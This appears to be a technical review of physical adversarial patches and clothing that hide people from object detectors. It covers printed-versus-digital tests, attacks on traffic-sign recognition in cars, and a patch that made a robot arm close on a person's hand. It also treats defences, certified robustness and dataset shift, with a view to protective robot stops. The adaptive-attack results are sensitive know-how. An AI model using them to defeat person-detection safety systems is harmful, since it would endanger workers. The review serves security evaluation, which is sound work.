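The teams that design adversarial patches and clothing usually also test them. They choose the detector, the camera position, the lighting and the definition of a miss, so their success rates probably reflect conditions that favour the attack. Sceptics suspect that a pattern loses much of its effect once it is printed, and that a complete machine can tolerate errors that would count as failures in a test of the detector alone. Few studies have checked this with printed patterns, and several of those used traffic signs instead of people.

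### Light, colour, size and angle

Schack, Petrovic and Saukh (2024), in *Breaking the Illusion*, compared printed patches with digital copies in the same scene. In a room at Graz University of Technology, they placed a bottle, a cup, a plant in a vase, a tennis racket, a spoon and a picture of a person in front of a webcam, with a lamp of adjustable colour. One patch, made for YOLOv3, is meant to suppress all detections wherever it appears in the image. The other, made for YOLOv5, has to overlap the object that the attacker wants to hide.

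The team evaluated the YOLOv3 patch by measuring the mAP over all objects, which falls as the patch becomes more effective. Larger patches worked better, both printed and digital. Both versions tolerated rotation of up to 40 degrees around two axes but lost their effect beyond 20 degrees around the third.

Light made a bigger difference. The researchers fixed the camera's exposure time and brightened the room until parts of the image turned pure white. The printed patch then had no effect, while the digital copy worked at every brightness. The brightest setting was only 61 lux, far dimmer than a normal factory hall, so the failure came from overexposure, which a camera that adjusts its exposure would often avoid.

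The printed patch also failed in light from blue to magenta, whereas recolouring the image digitally weakened the patch only slightly. For a fairer comparison, the team trained a small neural network to find the changes in hue, brightness, contrast and saturation that best imitated the lamp. In the example they highlight, YOLOv3 reached an mAP of 0.40 in the real scene but only 0.14 in the imitation.

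These two values probably explain a figure in the trade press. In *Defending Against Adversarial AI Attacks on Machine Vision Systems*, Amos (2025) writes that environmental factors cut patch success rates by up to 64% in field tests. He names no source in the text, but Schack and colleagues report a discrepancy of up to 64%, which is the gap between 0.40 and 0.14 as a share of 0.40. They measured it indoors, under one colour of light, and it is a difference in the detector's score, so it does not mean that 64% of attacks stopped working. If YOLOv3 had an mAP of 1 without any patch, the digital patch would have lowered it by 0.86 and the printed one by 0.60, so printing would have removed about 30% of the effect. That percentage would be larger if the detector had started from a lower score.

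The appendix gives results for the picture of a person, which are more relevant to person detectors.

| Patch over the picture of a person | Average confidence score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.70 |
| 7 cm, facing the camera, normal light | 0.19 |
| 4 cm | 0.68 |
| 11 cm | 0.00 |
| 7 cm, rotated by 60 degrees | 0.37 to 0.64, depending on the axis |
| 7 cm, at 4 lux | 0.63 |
| 7 cm, at 61 lux | 0.01 |
| 7 cm, in pinkish-red light | 0.62 |

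At a threshold of 0.5, the detector usually found the person again if the patch was too small, the room too dark or the light too red. Bright light made this patch more effective, although it had stopped the YOLOv3 patch from working. With the tennis racket, bright light made the patch less effective. Real conditions can therefore strengthen or weaken a patch, and tests on one object don't reliably predict results on another.

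### The Joint Research Centre's two criteria

In *Exploring the Feasibility of Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2023), Hamon and Junklewitz of the European Commission's Joint Research Centre assessed an attack on traffic signs as security analysts would. The attack was GRAPHITE, a published method for computing stickers that make a neural network mistake one sign for another chosen by the attacker.

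The attack was judged on reproducibility and applicability. Reproducibility is whether an analyst can rebuild the attack from the published description and code and get similar results. Applicability is whether the attack still works in conditions the attacker cannot control.

The published success rate was 77.53%, averaged over images altered by computer to imitate different views. Hamon and Junklewitz reached 75.37% with their own version, but only after repairing faults in the published code and finding settings that the paper left out. When they used a different set of alterations, the rate fell to 54.97%. The attack had apparently adapted to the alterations used to compute it.

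To test the attack's applicability, the researchers simulated more disturbances on a computer. The attack succeeded in 70% of cases without these additions and in 23% after a change of perspective. When they combined a crooked, discoloured sticker with changes in brightness, saturation and perspective, it succeeded in 7% to 18% of cases. They also put printed stickers on a real stop sign in a laboratory. They report no success rate for this test, but a small change in the camera's angle could decide whether the attack worked.

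Hamon and Junklewitz concluded that people with expertise in AI and security but limited time could not produce stickers that worked reliably, even in a laboratory. Attacks on real roads would take significant resources and knowledge. This is good evidence that such attacks are harder than a published percentage suggests, but it concerns a single method and a different task. The sticker has to sit in an exact place and produce one particular wrong answer, whereas clothing only has to keep the detection score below the threshold, and the newer designs cover most of the body.

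### Tests on commercial cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), who are not the AdvTiles team, had more success with reproduction in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*. They rebuilt three sign attacks without the original code but with advice from the original researchers. On research models, the rebuilt attacks succeeded 60.5%, 84.5% and 98.7% of the time, compared with 63.5%, 60.5% and 98.8% in the original papers.

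They then drove four car models from best-selling brands past stop signs and speed limit signs carrying the printed patterns. The cars' software was secret, so the team computed the patterns on two public detectors and relied on them transferring to the cars. They tried 30 combinations of attack, public detector, car and sign three times each, and 28 never worked. The other two worked every time, both against the same car's stop sign recognition, and one of them used an attack with a published transfer rate of only 18.9%. The average success rate was 6.67%, compared with the average of 51.6% for transfer reported in the original papers. That 6.67% doesn't describe any of the cars, because three resisted every attack and one had a weakness that an attacker could exploit reliably.

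The team suspects that many of the attacks failed because of the cars' memory. Three of the four models stored a sign after detecting it for one second and still reacted to it a minute later. A patch must work throughout the approach to hide a sign from such a car. When the researchers recalculated earlier results on this basis, some success rates of 50% to 90% fell to 6.6% or less.

Memory cannot explain all the results on the car park roof, though. The car on which two attacks worked remembers stop signs, and all six attacks tried on the only car without such a memory failed. Poor transfer to unknown networks is at least as likely an explanation. Memory would still matter for a robot that stays stopped until somebody resets it, because a single detection would end the danger.

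### A patch that misled a robot arm

The experiment closest to a workplace is in *Physical Adversarial Attack on a Robotic Arm* (2022), in which Jia, Poskitt and colleagues attacked a UR10e, a common industrial arm designed to work beside people. An industrial company had developed a demonstration in which the arm took cards from visitors' hands. A camera on the gripper sent images to YOLOv3, which had been trained to detect cards. The arm followed the card, and once the reported position had stayed the same for two seconds, the gripper closed there.

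The team stuck printed patches on the cards. An untargeted patch only had to make YOLOv3 misjudge the card's position, while a targeted one had to shift the reported position onto the hand that held the card. The team assumed that the attacker could read the detector's weights and the program that turned positions into commands, but could not change any software. Computing a patch took only 50 photographs.

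The untargeted patch succeeded in 18 of 20 trials. The targeted patch made the gripper close on the person's hand in 5 of 20 trials (25%). In the other 15, the gripper closed somewhere else, but never on the card. With so few trials, the 25% is consistent with a true rate from about 9% to 49%. The paper's combined success rate of 57.5% does not measure injuries, because the untargeted patch did not aim at the hand.

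The rates on stored images had been 100% and 23%, so printing weakened this attack very little. The attack also had to mislead the detector steadily for two seconds before the gripper would close. Jia and colleagues had photographed cards against similar backgrounds and from a camera view like the robot's, which probably helped.

The network under attack guided the gripper and had no protective task. The arm's 14 safety functions, including limits on speed, power and force, kept working, so the team could test with real hands. The experiment therefore shows that a printed pattern can cause a dangerous movement in a complete control system, but it did not involve a protective stop that missed a person. If a neural network were the protective device, the other safety functions might limit the force of a collision but would not necessarily prevent it.

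### What the studies count as success

Some researchers who work on patches also criticise how their field measures success. According to *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025), physical tests are often unsystematic, present isolated successes and use frame-by-frame rates that do not allow a fair comparison. Its own tests used patches shown on screens in a fixed set-up and averaged the detector's highest score in each frame, which avoids choosing a threshold.

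A high confidence threshold makes an attack look stronger. Huang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *AdvSerial*, filmed people in printed clothing with a surveillance camera mounted 3 metres high indoors and 5 metres high outdoors. At a threshold of 0.5, YOLOv5 missed the wearer in 392 of 525 images, or 74.8%. The average score was 0.39, so a threshold of 0.3 would probably have detected many of these people, but also caused more needless stops.

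Requiring more overlap between the detector's box and the person can inflate an attack's measured success even more. In a digital test by the same team, clothing with a random pattern counted as hiding people from YOLOv2 in 14.3% of images at a required overlap of 0.5, 28.0% at 0.7 and 96.8% at 0.9. YOLOv2 still detected most of these people, but its boxes did not fit them closely enough to count. Results barely changed between 0.1 and 0.5, so the usual value of 0.5 adds little inflation.

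Tests at close range and from the front also favour the attacker. *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern* (2026) describes some earlier methods as effective only within 30 degrees of the front and at distances of 3 to 6 metres. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (2025) reports that earlier physical experiments used a distance of 4 metres, and Yan and colleagues tested at no more than 1.5 metres. This criticism applies less to newer clothing such as the AdvTiles of Wang and colleagues. The 2026 thermal study covered all angles and distances up to 20 metres.

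Movement matters as well. Huang and colleagues recorded how often the detector found the same kinds of clothing in different activities.

| Clothing, worn and filmed | Standing | Turning | Walking | Swinging the arms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Natural-looking pattern from 2021 | 75% | 79% | 85% | 89% |
| Texture of Hu and colleagues, 2022 | 8% | 22% | 53% | 61% |
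| Pattern of Huang and colleagues, 2026 | 9% | 18% | 36% | 29% |

The 2022 texture hides its wearer almost perfectly when he stands still, but the detector finds him in more than half of the frames when he walks. A study that filmed only people standing still would therefore overstate how well the texture works. The results come from only ten videos, and successive frames show the same person in almost the same position, so hundreds of frames provide far fewer independent tests.

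Counting single frames also does not show whether the misses come at the dangerous moment. In *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025), a car drove towards a person holding a printed patch until the car touched them. When the person held a blank sheet instead, the small detector YOLOv4-tiny found them with a score above 0.9. With the patch, it missed them continuously for more than two seconds, from a distance of 4 metres until contact. The car must therefore have averaged less than 2 metres per second, roughly the speed of a mobile robot. The team calls this a simple test and says it could not strictly control the conditions.

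Results vary widely when old patterns are retested. Huang and colleagues measured a success rate of 52.6% for the original KU Leuven patch of 2019 on YOLOv2, the detector it was made for. The smallest version of YOLOv8 still found 92% of the people, so it missed only 8%. *VFACamou* (2026) lists success rates of 47.8% for the 2019 method on YOLOv8 and 0.12% on YOLOv9. The two retests, from the same year, probably differ on YOLOv8 because they placed the pattern on the body differently or used different versions of the network. An old pattern may therefore do little against a new detector, but an attacker can compute a new pattern.

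### A fixed camera in a known hall

Most studies try to make a pattern work anywhere. In a factory, the camera stays in place, the background hardly changes and the lamps are the same every day. This makes it easier to tailor a patch to the site, as Thys and colleagues suggested. An attacker who works there can test the patch repeatedly. The robot arm experiment suggests that a few dozen suitable pictures may be enough to make one if the attacker also has the detector's weights.

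The same stability helps the designer, who can choose the camera position and test every part of the monitored area. *AdvScene* (2026) proposes a suitable test, which reconstructs a real place on the computer and examines one unchanging patch from many distances, angles and camera paths. Huang and colleagues recommend several cameras with overlapping views and angles steeper than 45 degrees, from which the head and shoulders partly hide a pattern on the chest. Their own simulation only weakly supports the advice on angles, because their pattern succeeded almost always up to 60 degrees and still in about 57% of frames between 80 and 90 degrees.

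| Choice in a published test | Whom it favours, compared with a fixed camera above a robot | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 0.5 or more | Attacker | The designer can set a lower one, as far as false alarms allow |
| Required overlap above 0.5 | Attacker | A slightly misplaced box would still stop the robot |
| Short distance, wearer facing the camera | Attacker | Workers turn around, and the camera may be farther away |
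| Pattern computed without the detector's weights | Defender | An insider may obtain the weights |
| Pattern computed for scenes in general | Defender | An attacker can film the hall |

None of these experiments attacked a person detector sold as a protective device. Huang and colleagues used a commercial surveillance camera but ran public research networks on its images, and the four cars were tested only on signs. Amos recommends printing known adversarial patterns and moving them past the cameras during a factory's acceptance tests, under different lighting and at different angles. For a protective device, the manufacturer would also have to compute patterns using the device's own weights, since patterns computed for other networks are usually weaker.

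## Defences against patches and what they guarantee

A manufacturer can add a defence to a detector that printed patterns defeat. The evidence for empirical defences comes from experiments in which researchers test them against known attacks and count how many of the hidden people the detector now finds. Certified defences also come with a mathematical proof that no patch of a stated size can hide a particular person in a particular image.

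### Four families of empirical defences

Empirical defences act at different points between the camera and the detector's final bounding boxes. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* sorts them into four families.

The first family of defences cleans the image before detection by finding suspicious areas and smoothing, blacking out or repainting them. Local Gradient Smoothing (LGS) smooths areas where neighbouring pixels differ sharply. IDBD and Jedi slide a small window across the image and measure the entropy of the pixels inside it, which is low on a plain grey overall and high where many different values are mixed. Jedi then uses a small network to complete the outline of the suspicious area and fills it in to match its surroundings. SAC and NAPGuard find patches with a separate neural network trained to recognise them.

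Another approach is to clip outlying values inside the detector. The network's layers represent each region of the image as a list of numbers called a feature vector. These vectors usually have a larger norm, or length, where the image contains a patch, so Feature Norm Clipping (FNC) sets a maximum. With a limit of 5, for example, FNC halves the vector (6, 8), whose length is 10, to (3, 4). This keeps the proportions but reduces the patch's influence on later layers. FNC works without locating the patch. A related method, APE, first looks for regions with outlying values and clips only those.

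Adversarial training repeatedly alters the training pictures to make the detector fail, then adjusts the detector's weights until it succeeds on the altered pictures. In the version the Tsinghua team tested, each colour value could change by at most 4 on a scale of 0 to 255, which people would hardly notice. A printed patch changes the pixels far more. The team knew of no adversarial training designed to protect object detectors against printed attacks.

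The fourth family adds a protective pattern to the image. The Universal Defensive Frame (UDF) is a fixed frame computed together with an attacking patch to counteract that patch. *Fight Fire with Fire* (2023) describes a related method that inserts a small defensive patch, such as a picture of a zebra, to help detect an attack. The defensive patch's pattern and position can vary, which makes it harder for an attacker to prepare for.

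### Attackers who know the defence

In an adaptive attack, the attacker computes the patch against the detector and its defence together. A test with older patches shows only whether the defence stops an attacker who is unaware of it. That is a weak test for a product on sale, because an attacker can buy the device and study it.

Attackers compute a patch against a defended detector as they would any other patch, except that they also trace the detection score back through the defence. Some cleaning steps block this calculation, for instance by making an all-or-nothing choice about whether to black out a pixel. Attackers can get around this by treating the cleaned image as identical to the original when they trace the score back.

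The Tsinghua team demonstrated the difference by testing FNC on Faster R-CNN, with patches computed by the method of Thys and colleagues. The usual patch has an edge 20% as long as the diagonal of the person's box, or about 40 centimetres for somebody 1.8 metres tall whose box is half as wide as it is high. At this size, FNC kept the AP above 53%, compared with 37.30% for the undefended detector. The team then enlarged the patch in steps to 1.5 times that size, or about 60 centimetres.

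Against patches computed for the undefended detector, the AP with FNC stayed above 60% even at the larger sizes. Against patches computed for FNC, the AP fell quickly as the patches grew, and at 1.5 times the size FNC had no significant advantage. The patch had 300 by 300 adjustable pixels at every size, so the attacker gained from covering more of the body, not from optimising more pixels. A 60-centimetre board would be conspicuous, but a shirt and trousers cover more of the body without attracting the same attention.

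### One outfit against nine defences

The team therefore tested nine defences, covering all four families, against a printed shirt and trousers. They computed the patterns on a 3D model of a person in front of 376 background pictures and used 130 others for testing. During optimisation they shifted the patterns by small random amounts, because a pattern never sits in exactly the same place on two bodies.

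The digital tests covered Faster R-CNN and FCOS. Patterns computed on the undefended detector, or on the defended one where necessary, lowered the AP to at most 5.97% for Faster R-CNN and 6.74% for FCOS, whichever defence was in place. With harmless clothes in random colours, Faster R-CNN had an AP of 88.52% undefended but 48.46% with SAC, so a defence can itself cause misses.

The team then computed one pattern against three versions of Faster R-CNN together: undefended, adversarially trained, and protected by FNC. They had an outfit sewn with this pattern, along with outfits whose patterns each targeted a single version. Two actors turned around in front of a camera, and an image counted as a successful attack if no "person" box with a score above 0.5 overlapped the actor by more than 0.5. The table gives the ASR for Faster R-CNN, the only detector in the filmed test.

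| Defence | Clothes made for the undefended detector | Clothes made for adversarial training | Clothes made for FNC | Clothes made for all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.09% | 67.97% | 78.12% | 96.09% |
| LGS (cleaning) | 28.12% | 78.91% | 13.28% | 82.81% |
| IDBD (cleaning) | 25.00% | 50.78% | 56.25% | 69.53% |
| Jedi (cleaning) | 78.91% | 83.59% | 96.88% | 87.50% |
| SAC (cleaning) | 96.09% | 67.97% | 78.12% | 96.09% |
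| NAPGuard (cleaning) | 96.09% | 67.97% | 78.12% | 96.09% |
| FNC (clipping) | 95.31% | 46.88% | 99.22% | 98.44% |
| APE (clipping) | 92.19% | 65.62% | 75.00% | 94.53% |
| Adversarial training | 5.47% | 76.56% | 7.81% | 64.84% |
| UDF (frame) | 72.66% | 71.09% | 33.59% | 81.25% |

Adversarial training shows most clearly why the attacker's knowledge matters. The adversarially trained detector missed the actors in 5.47% of images when their clothes were made to fool the undefended network, but in 76.56% when the clothes were made against it. SAC and NAPGuard had exactly the same rates as no defence in every column, evidently because their patch-finding networks did not recognise a whole garment as a patch.

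The combined outfit had a success rate of at least 64.84% against all nine defences. All the rates are multiples of 1/128, so the team apparently used 128 images, and 96.09% means the attack succeeded on 123 of them. The paper's abstract gives 96.06%, which is probably an error because it matches no whole number of images. Even allowing for the small sample and the threshold of 0.5, which favours the attacker, the success rates are too high for the defences to be considered effective.

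The ASR also varied with viewing angle and distance. At 4 metres, the defences worked best when the camera saw the actor from the side, where little of the pattern was visible. From the front, the ASR was above 80% with every defence. Beyond 6 metres, the ASR dropped markedly with LGS and UDF, but averaged over all angles it stayed above 20% with every defence at every distance.

Defences did better in an independent comparison that used patches instead of clothes. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 defences on 11 detectors with 94 kinds of patch. Without a defence, the average AP for people was 30.74%. NAPGuard, which had no effect against clothes, raised it to 75.94%, and NutNet, which uses a generative network to find patches, raised it to 76.53%.

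Zheng and colleagues also found problems that would matter in a machine. The defence PAD was among the best in the digital tests and withstood adaptive attacks fairly well, but it needed about 30 seconds per image, in which time a worker walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 48 metres. In filmed tests, PAD sometimes mistook the person for a patch and removed them from the image. SAC was easy to bypass with an adaptive attack. Retraining it on a wider range of patches raised its AP against one kind absent from its training from 4.17% to 71.29%, but the same retraining raised another defence's AP only from 18.29% to 22.36%. It is therefore hard to predict from a defence's training how well it will handle new patches.

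### Filtering by contrast at several scales

Three members of the Tsinghua team helped develop Adversarial Spectrum Defense (ASD), which is intended to work against adversarial clothes as well as patches. Zhang, Chang and colleagues presented ASD in April 2026 in *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition*. It cleans the image and then passes it to an adversarially trained detector.

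ASD converts the image to grey and divides it into blocks of two by two pixels. In each block it compares left with right, top with bottom, and one diagonal with the other, taking half the difference between the sums of the two pairs of pixels. If black is 0 and white is 1, a small checkerboard with values of 0.9 and 0.1 gives a diagonal difference of 0.8. A block from plain overalls, with values of 0.50 on the left and 0.52 on the right, gives only 0.02. ASD smooths these results over neighbouring blocks and marks everything above 0.17 as suspicious. It then repeats the calculation on two coarser versions of the image to find larger patterns, and blurs the marked areas.

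A distant person may be so small that the filter blurs the whole body. The detector therefore runs on the original image and on three filtered versions, and the program merges the boxes. On one graphics card, this increased the time per image from 22.5 to 56.8 milliseconds. A worker walks 5.5 centimetres in the extra 34.3 milliseconds.

The team designed three adaptive attacks on ASD. The first traced the score back through the filter, the second added a penalty for strong contrasts, and the third restricted the pattern to a narrow range of brightness. They reported the strongest result for each setting. The table gives the AP for Faster R-CNN under these attacks.

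| Protection | No attack | Patch of Thys and colleagues | Patch on a T-shirt | Texture of Hu and colleagues | AdvCaT camouflage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.21% | 36.99% | 8.93% | 0.21% | 0.32% |
| Adversarial training | 95.96% | 55.46% | 9.59% | 29.08% | 39.59% |
| ASD | 96.34% | 58.78% | 60.16% | 15.86% | 4.71% |
| Both | 96.12% | 88.00% | 62.04% | 70.08% | 54.64% |

With both protections, AP averaged 68.69% over the four attacks, compared with 46.96% for the best older defence, also combined with adversarial training. This is real progress, but with an AP of 54.64% against camouflage, the detector still misses many people or ranks them below false alarms. The paper reports a lead of 10.15 percentage points over earlier defences on YOLOv8, but in its results ASD with adversarial training reaches 57.81% and LGS with adversarial training 53.14%, a lead of only 4.67 points. The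 adversarially trained YOLOv8 also reached an AP of just 66.25% on undisturbed images, a large loss of accuracy for a protective device.

The reasoning for combining ASD with adversarial training has a gap. The team proves that if no pixel changes by more than a small amount, the contrasts that ASD measures stay small too. They then conclude that any pattern with small contrasts must be a small change, which adversarial training can handle. This does not follow, because a large area of a single colour has no internal contrast, however much that colour differs from the original. Broad, soft shapes, or two colours that look equally bright in greyscale, could therefore pass the filter. It is somewhat reassuring that the attack with the contrast penalty, which could have found such patterns, lowered the AP for the cardboard-type patch only to 88.00%. The weaker result against camouflage, which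 uses only four muted colours, is less reassuring.

The filmed test adds little evidence. With both protections, the AP was 100% for people in the 2022 texture and in AdvCaT, but those clothes had been made for the undefended detector, and adversarial training alone had already reached 99.01% and 100%. The test of the nine defences showed that such an advantage can disappear quickly once the clothes are made for the trained network. Zhang and colleagues ran all these tests themselves, so a manufacturer would need to attack ASD independently, with printed clothes made for it.

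### Certified defences

Certification replaces the search for the strongest attack with a proof that covers every attack within stated limits, including future ones. These limits, called the threat model, usually specify the number of patches, their size and shape, and where they may lie. Inside the patch, the attacker may choose any colours, including ones no printer could produce.

*DetectorGuard* (2021) was the first general framework of this kind for attacks that hide objects. It uses an image classifier with proven resistance to patches to look for signs of an object, and raises an alarm if the ordinary detector's boxes do not account for them. Alarms suit robots, which can respond by stopping. However, DetectorGuard raised false alarms on 1.4% to 5.2% of clean images, depending on the detector and the dataset. At ten images a second, a robot that stopped at every alarm would stop needlessly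 about every seven seconds, even at the 1.4% rate.

*ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) defends against patches without raising alarms. It draws 30 vertical and 30 horizontal lines across the image. For each line it covers first one side and then the other and runs an ordinary detector on what remains, which gives 120 partly covered images. Wherever a single patch lies in the picture, some of these images hide it completely, so the attacker cannot influence what the detector finds in them. ObjectSeeker also runs the detector on the full image and removes duplicate boxes.

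Removing duplicates is the delicate step, because an attacker could try to plant a false box that makes the program delete the correct one. ObjectSeeker deletes a box from a covered image only if a box from the full image covers more than 60% of it. Suppose a worker's true box has 20,000 pixels, and the detector finds part of him in a box of 10,000 pixels, of which 2,000 lie outside the true box. Any box that replaces it must cover more than 6,000 of those 10,000 pixels. At most 2,000 of them can lie outside the worker, so more than 4,000 pixels, or 20% of his true box, remain covered. The final result therefore always includes a box on him. In general, the guaranteed share is

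(0.6 × area of the partial box − its area outside the person) / area of the person's true box

A computer certifies an object in a test picture by checking that, for every permitted patch position, at least one image without the patch produces a suitable box. The main results count any overlap, however small, as success. The table gives the share of objects certified. Both methods used the same ordinary detector, YOLOR, and the patch was a square covering 1% of the image. VOC and COCO are public image collections with 20 and 80 kinds of object, respectively.

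| Position of the patch | ObjectSeeker, VOC | DetectorGuard, VOC | ObjectSeeker, COCO | DetectorGuard, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far from the object | 58.9% | 32.7% | 41.5% | 13.7% |
| Close to it | 46.7% | 25.1% | 28.8% | 8.0% |
| On it | 18.0% | 12.0% | 15.5% | 3.0% |

ObjectSeeker reduced accuracy on clean images only slightly, with AP falling from 94.3% to 92.9% on VOC and from 70.3% to 69.3% on COCO. The increase in computation was larger, since the detector has to run more than 100 times per image. Using eight graphics processors and other optimisations, Xiang and colleagues reduced the processing time to 40 milliseconds per image.

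The last row applies to somebody who wears or carries a pattern. Its values are low partly because of the image collections. Almost half of the COCO objects are smaller than 1% of the image, so the patch can cover them entirely. People near a robot usually appear larger and might be certified more often, but the results are not broken down by kind of object. The detector may also still find objects that fail certification. Against one real attack with a single patch, Zheng and colleagues measured an AP for people of 69.16% with ObjectSeeker on YOLOv3, compared with 32.20% without a defence. NutNet reached 87.42% in the same test, but its robustness is not proven.

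Newer work mostly certifies image classifiers, which assign labels to a whole image. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025) reports that existing methods based on voting among parts of an image fail as patches grow. When the patch is 96 pixels a side, which the paper puts at about a quarter of the image, these methods cannot give a useful guarantee for any image in the ImageNet collection. *CertMask* (2025) reduces the computation needed to cover all patch positions but leaves patches of unknown size to future work. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) extends certified alarms to images that the network misclassifies even without a patch, which earlier methods could not certify.

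*PatchDEMUX* (2025) certifies classifiers that can assign several labels to one image. This could be useful for a protective stop if the designer crops the image to the protected zone, because the stop depends only on whether somebody is in that zone.

### The guarantee compared with a safety function

A certificate for a patch covering 1% of the image would cover some simple attacks near a robot. In an image of 416 by 416 pixels, such a patch is a square of about 42 pixels a side. On a worker who is 1.8 metres tall and fills 200 pixels of the image's height, it would measure about 37 centimetres a side, close to the size of the original cardboard patch. If the worker comes nearer, the same patch exceeds 1%. A printed shirt and trousers exceed it at almost any useful distance and may leave too little of the body visible for ObjectSeeker to detect the worker. Two patches are also harder to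 certify against than one. With two squares of 0.5% each, placed on the object, ObjectSeeker certified only 5.1% of objects in a sample of 200 VOC images.

The proof also covers only the test images. Certification needs the person's true position, marked by hand, so a device in use cannot check whether the guarantee applies to the worker in front of it. *MRCert* (2026) works towards certifying images that already contain a patch when they reach a deployed network. Until such methods work for person detectors, a manufacturer can only infer from test images how often the guarantee will hold in a customer's hall.

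PL d limits dangerous failures per hour, whereas certification gives the share of objects in still pictures that have a guarantee. The 18.0% on VOC was measured at a threshold where the detector found 80% of the objects without an attack. Of every 100 objects, 18 had a guarantee, 62 were found on clean images but had no guarantee, and 20 were missed even without a patch. The proof doesn't cover misses caused by crouching or poor light, so even if every test picture were certified, other measures, such as a second kind of sensor, would have to deal with most causes of dangerous failure.

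## Detectors tested on datasets they were not trained on

Even when nobody uses an adversarial patch to avoid detection, a person detector can lose much of its accuracy if the camera, the place or the people differ from those in its training pictures. Researchers call this difference distribution shift and measure its effect with cross-dataset tests, training a detector on one dataset and running it on another without further training. Most of these tests use street scenes, because several research groups have filmed city streets from a car and drawn a box around every person recorded.

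### The log-average miss rate

Studies of pedestrian detection usually report the log-average miss rate instead of AP, and lower values are better. Researchers lower the confidence threshold step by step and note the miss rate, the share of people missed, at nine points, from one false alarm per hundred images to one per image. Each point allows about 1.8 times as many false alarms as the one before. The final score is the geometric mean of the nine miss rates MR₁ to MR₉:

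log-average miss rate = exp( (ln MR₁ + ln MR₂ + … + ln MR₉) / 9 )

If a detector misses 32% of people at the strictest point, and its miss rate falls by a fifth at each step to 5.4% at the last, its log-average miss rate is 13.1%. The ordinary average would be 15.4%. The log-average is lower because it is a geometric mean, which gives more weight to the low miss rates, and these occur where the detector raises the most false alarms.

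Even at the strictest point, a robot processing ten images a second would stop needlessly about every ten seconds. The robot would need a higher threshold, at which the detector misses more people than the score indicates.

The usual score also leaves some people out, because it covers only the "reasonable" subset: people at least 50 pixels tall and at least 65% visible. Feifel, Franke and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*, object that this can exclude somebody standing directly in front of the car. They defined a group of clearly visible people at least 190 pixels tall. That height corresponds to a distance of about 22 metres, which is what a car needs to brake from 30 kilometres per hour.

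They then trained 44 detectors of four designs. The best design had an average score of 9.1% on the reasonable subset and 3.8% on the nearby people (lower is better), so distant pedestrians account for most of the usual score. At a threshold of 0.01, 37 of the 44 detectors found all 348 nearby people in the test pictures, and the other seven apparently missed one each. This is encouraging for robots, since the people at risk are close to the camera. However, even with each detector set to its own best threshold, the one with the fewest false alarms drew 0.48 boxes per image in places with no person nearby, or about five a second at ten images a second.

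### From one street to another

The best-known cross-dataset study, *Generalizable Pedestrian Detection* (Hasan, Liao and colleagues, 2020), compares detectors designed for pedestrians with detectors designed for any kind of object. Its datasets include Caltech, which is ten hours of video recorded from a car in Los Angeles, and CityPersons, which covers 27 cities in Germany and neighbouring countries. The table gives log-average miss rates on the reasonable subset.

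| Detector | Tested on Caltech, trained on Caltech | Tested on Caltech, trained on CityPersons | Tested on CityPersons, trained on CityPersons | Tested on CityPersons, trained on Caltech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFNet (specialised) | 6.1% | 17.8% | 12.0% | 47.3% |
| CSP (specialised) | 5.0% | 12.1% | 11.0% | 43.7% |
| BGCNet (specialised) | 4.1% | 10.2% | 8.8% | 41.4% |
| Faster R-CNN (general) | 9.7% | 11.8% | 16.4% | 40.8% |
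| Cascade R-CNN (general) | 6.2% | 8.8% | 11.2% | 36.5% |

BGCNet led on both datasets when it was trained and tested on the same one, but Cascade R-CNN beat it in both cross-dataset tests. Hasan and colleagues attribute this to tuning for particular benchmarks. Many detectors start from preset box shapes, which designers of pedestrian detectors match to the people in a popular benchmark. When the team made such adaptations to an older version of Faster R-CNN, its miss rate on CityPersons fell from 24.1% to 15.4%, but its miss rate on Caltech, after the same training, rose from 17.6% to 21.1%.

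The evidence for general detectors is weaker than these figures suggest. When the team trained the two versions on Caltech and tested them on CityPersons, the adapted one did better (46.9% against 52.4%). CSP also beat Cascade R-CNN on CityPersons (11.8% against 15.1%) after both had been trained on CrowdHuman, a dataset of web images. The choice of training images mattered more than the type of detector. The detectors in the last column of the table differ by at most 11 percentage points, but each did 24 to 35 points worse on CityPersons when trained on Caltech instead of CityPersons.

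Researchers had known about the problem since at least 2017, when *CityPersons* introduced the dataset of that name. It reported that a detector trained on KITTI, a dataset of driving scenes, had a miss rate of 8.37% on KITTI and 51.21% on CityPersons. Both datasets come largely from German streets, so even a moderate change in the data can multiply the miss rate.

### Why a new dataset causes misses

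Datasets usually differ in several ways at once, and cross-dataset tests rarely separate the effects. One difference is the apparent size of people, which depends on the camera's resolution and its distance from them. In a follow-up study, *Pedestrian Detection*, Hasan, Liao and colleagues (2022) note that CityPersons closely resembles EuroCity Persons (ECP), a larger collection from 31 European cities, in camera position, image resolution and region. Yet the miss rate of Cascade R-CNN on ECP was 6.9% after training on ECP and 17.4% after training on CityPersons. For people between 50 and 75 pixels tall, the corresponding rates were 12.6% and 40.5%.

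Part of that loss probably comes from the amount of training data, since ECP has about ten times as many labeled people as CityPersons. Cascade R-CNN showed no loss in the opposite direction. Its miss rate on CityPersons was 10.9% after training on ECP and 11.2% after training on CityPersons itself.

Camera height changes both the shape and size of a person in the image. A camera on a car shows people upright and from the side, while one on a factory ceiling shows mainly heads and shoulders. *ROD-Dataset* (2026), which introduces pictures of street obstacles for pedestrian warning systems, makes the same point about a detector trained on images taken from a car roof and used at eye level one metre from an obstacle. Workers near a robot usually occupy more pixels than distant pedestrians, so viewing angle probably matters more than small size in a factory.

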